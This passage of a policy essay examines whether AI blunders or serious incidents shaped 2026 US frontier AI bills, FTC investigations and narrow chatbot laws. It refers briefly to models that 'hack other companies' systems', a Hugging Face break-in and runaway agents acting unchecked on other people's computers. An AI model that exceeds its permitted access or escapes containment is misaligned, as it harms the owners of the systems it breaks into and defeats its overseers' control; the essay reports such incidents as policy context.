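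Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, cited experts first and runaway agents second in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act made similar arguments in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited both incidents and experts. But Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, cited neither and argued only that companies should show they have done their homework.

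None of these statements mentions a comic chatbot failure. The closest is a letter to the Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, signed with many others on 16 September. The signatories base their case for binding standards mainly on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, but they add that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust "by releasing products that endanger users". They use harm from ordinary products as evidence about the companies, and this kind of reasoning could turn a blunder into an argument about catastrophe. But they refer only to products that endanger users, and including comic errors, such as wrong answers about pizza, would have weakened their case.

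### Bills that came before the event

Members of Congress were already considering regulating frontier AI before the break-in. Trahan and Obernolte had published a draft of the Great American AI Act, the larger bill from which the FRONTIER Act came, by 4 June 2026, about seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act was introduced (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). California had gone further without any such event, passing SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk from the largest models, in September 2025.

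An earlier event may have mattered as much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented skill at hacking. Trump administration officials had spent the previous months dismissing national security concerns about AI. The announcement was a demonstration of ability, not a blunder or an accident, and in the two-factor model it raises *c*, the perceived chance that AI becomes very capable. A legislator would then find it harder to keep believing that chatbots are too stupid to be dangerous.

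The break-in probably affected what the bills contained and how hard their sponsors pushed. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. His proposal to add these rules is better evidence of influence than a general reference to the incident in a speech, because it connects the incident to a specific change he wanted in the bill.

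The bills' treatment of state laws changed as well. In July the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promoted a single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In December, Hashim and colleagues noted, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The break-ins may have made it harder to defend weakening any safety rule, but so may the insiders' warnings in September or the Democrats' success in the November elections, and the published record is not enough to separate their effects.

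Sponsors' stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced them. They write press releases to persuade, so they cite the most impressive recent event, whether or not it changed their minds. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about AI's threat to humanity for years. Another sponsor might have started worrying when Bing insulted a reporter in 2023, but cited the Hugging Face incident in 2026 because it sounds more serious. Blunders could therefore have influenced legislators without appearing in their statements.

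A case history can't show what would have happened without the event, and choosing cases by their results makes the problem worse. Suppose 200 AI blunders make national news over five years, and ten of them come before a new rule. A historian who starts with the ten rules will find a blunder before every one, but will miss that 95 per cent of the blunders led to no rule and that some of the ten rules might have appeared anyway. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate of either kind. Effects can also be slow to appear, as they were after Gemini, so a blunder that seems to have had no effect may still be cited in the opening paragraph of an order two years from now.

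### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, could investigate AI companies without waiting for Congress to act. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that by the end of September the agency was investigating both companies amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. In mid-October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) connected the subpoenas to growing public concern about frontier models. Axios ran its report on the same demands under two headlines, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and another about "consumer harms".

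The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that tells customers it tests its models safely could be deceiving them if those tests let models act unchecked on other people's computers. The law does not require the harm to come from a product on sale. Still, a consumer protection agency is poorly suited to preventing extinction. It can punish a company for a misleading promise, but a developer that admits it cannot control its models might not have deceived anyone.

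The agency had used the same long-standing law on an ordinary chatbot's mistakes three years earlier. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a long demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency asked, among other things, how the company dealt with false and damaging statements that ChatGPT made about real people. It was therefore familiar with the company and the technology's unreliability when it began asking about break-ins. That may have saved it some time in 2026, though no public evidence connects the two investigations.

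### Time spent on narrow fixes

Blunders could leave lawmakers less time for catastrophic risk by drawing them into narrow fixes. Congress has worked on many narrow AI bills. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists other bills on impersonation, fraud and the copying of people's voices and likenesses.

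Most of these bills, however, respond to suicide, sexual abuse or theft. If they delay a law on catastrophic risk, the delay would come mostly from grave harms that people suffer now rather than from comic blunders. The clearest rules that followed from blunders took almost no legislative time, because judges wrote the orders on invented cases and the president signed the order on biased models.

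Disagreement over what bills should contain also seems to have been a bigger obstacle to frontier legislation than a shortage of time. Tech Policy Press found that narrow bills often won support from both parties, while broader ones on children's safety split them over issues such as whether federal law should override state law. The Great American AI Act raised the same dispute. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

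The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress also tends to introduce far more AI legislation than it passes. According to the September letter to House leaders, committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If those bills were waiting for a vote, what they lacked was the attention of party leaders, who decide what reaches the floor. Crowding out is most plausible in the competition for that attention. A leader willing to give AI only a little time before an election may well choose a popular bill on children's chatbots over a disputed one on runaway models, and then tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI.

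### Habits and powers that carry over

Work on small failures might instead prepare lawmakers for larger ones, and some have moved in that direction. In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt and Brian Schatz, with colleagues from both parties, wrote to eight AI companies about reports of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves. They asked for research into chatbots' psychological effects and for prompt, consistent disclosures whenever a company releases a model (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). Those disclosures could cover a model's hacking ability as well as how it responds to teenagers.

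Senator Schiff's bills follow a similar order. In June 2026, he and Republican Senator John Curtis introduced a bill on children and chatbots that included design safeguards and parental controls (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children*, 2026). Less than six months later, in December, he introduced a licensing system for the most advanced models. His office described the December legislation as a "major AI safety package" in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

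The senator had been learning about AI from experts for four years, so a long-standing interest could explain both bills, and the first did not necessarily lead to the second. The British plan to bring every chatbot under the Online Safety Act is somewhat stronger evidence of such a link, because an investigation of one product exposed a gap in the law and the government moved to close it. Even so, all of these examples began with harm to real people rather than with a joke.

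Whether the response to a consumer AI failure helps with catastrophic risks also depends on the powers it creates. A duty to report incidents, an agency with technical staff or a right to inspect a company's models could all be useful. A certificate that a lawyer has checked the citations could not help, and neither could a contract term on political neutrality, unless officials use the contracts to demand other information about the models they buy.

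Researchers could test the habit-building account with existing records. They would match each member of Congress who sponsored a bill on chatbots, deepfakes or AI errors before July 2026 with a colleague who had not, but who had the same party, committee and level of earlier interest in technology. If work on small failures builds habits, the sponsors should have signed on to the frontier bills sooner and in greater numbers after the Hugging Face attack, whereas they should have been slower if it uses up their time. Committee calendars, successive drafts of the bills and interviews with staff would help explain any difference, since staff often know which clauses someone wrote the week after a news story and which had been drafted years earlier.
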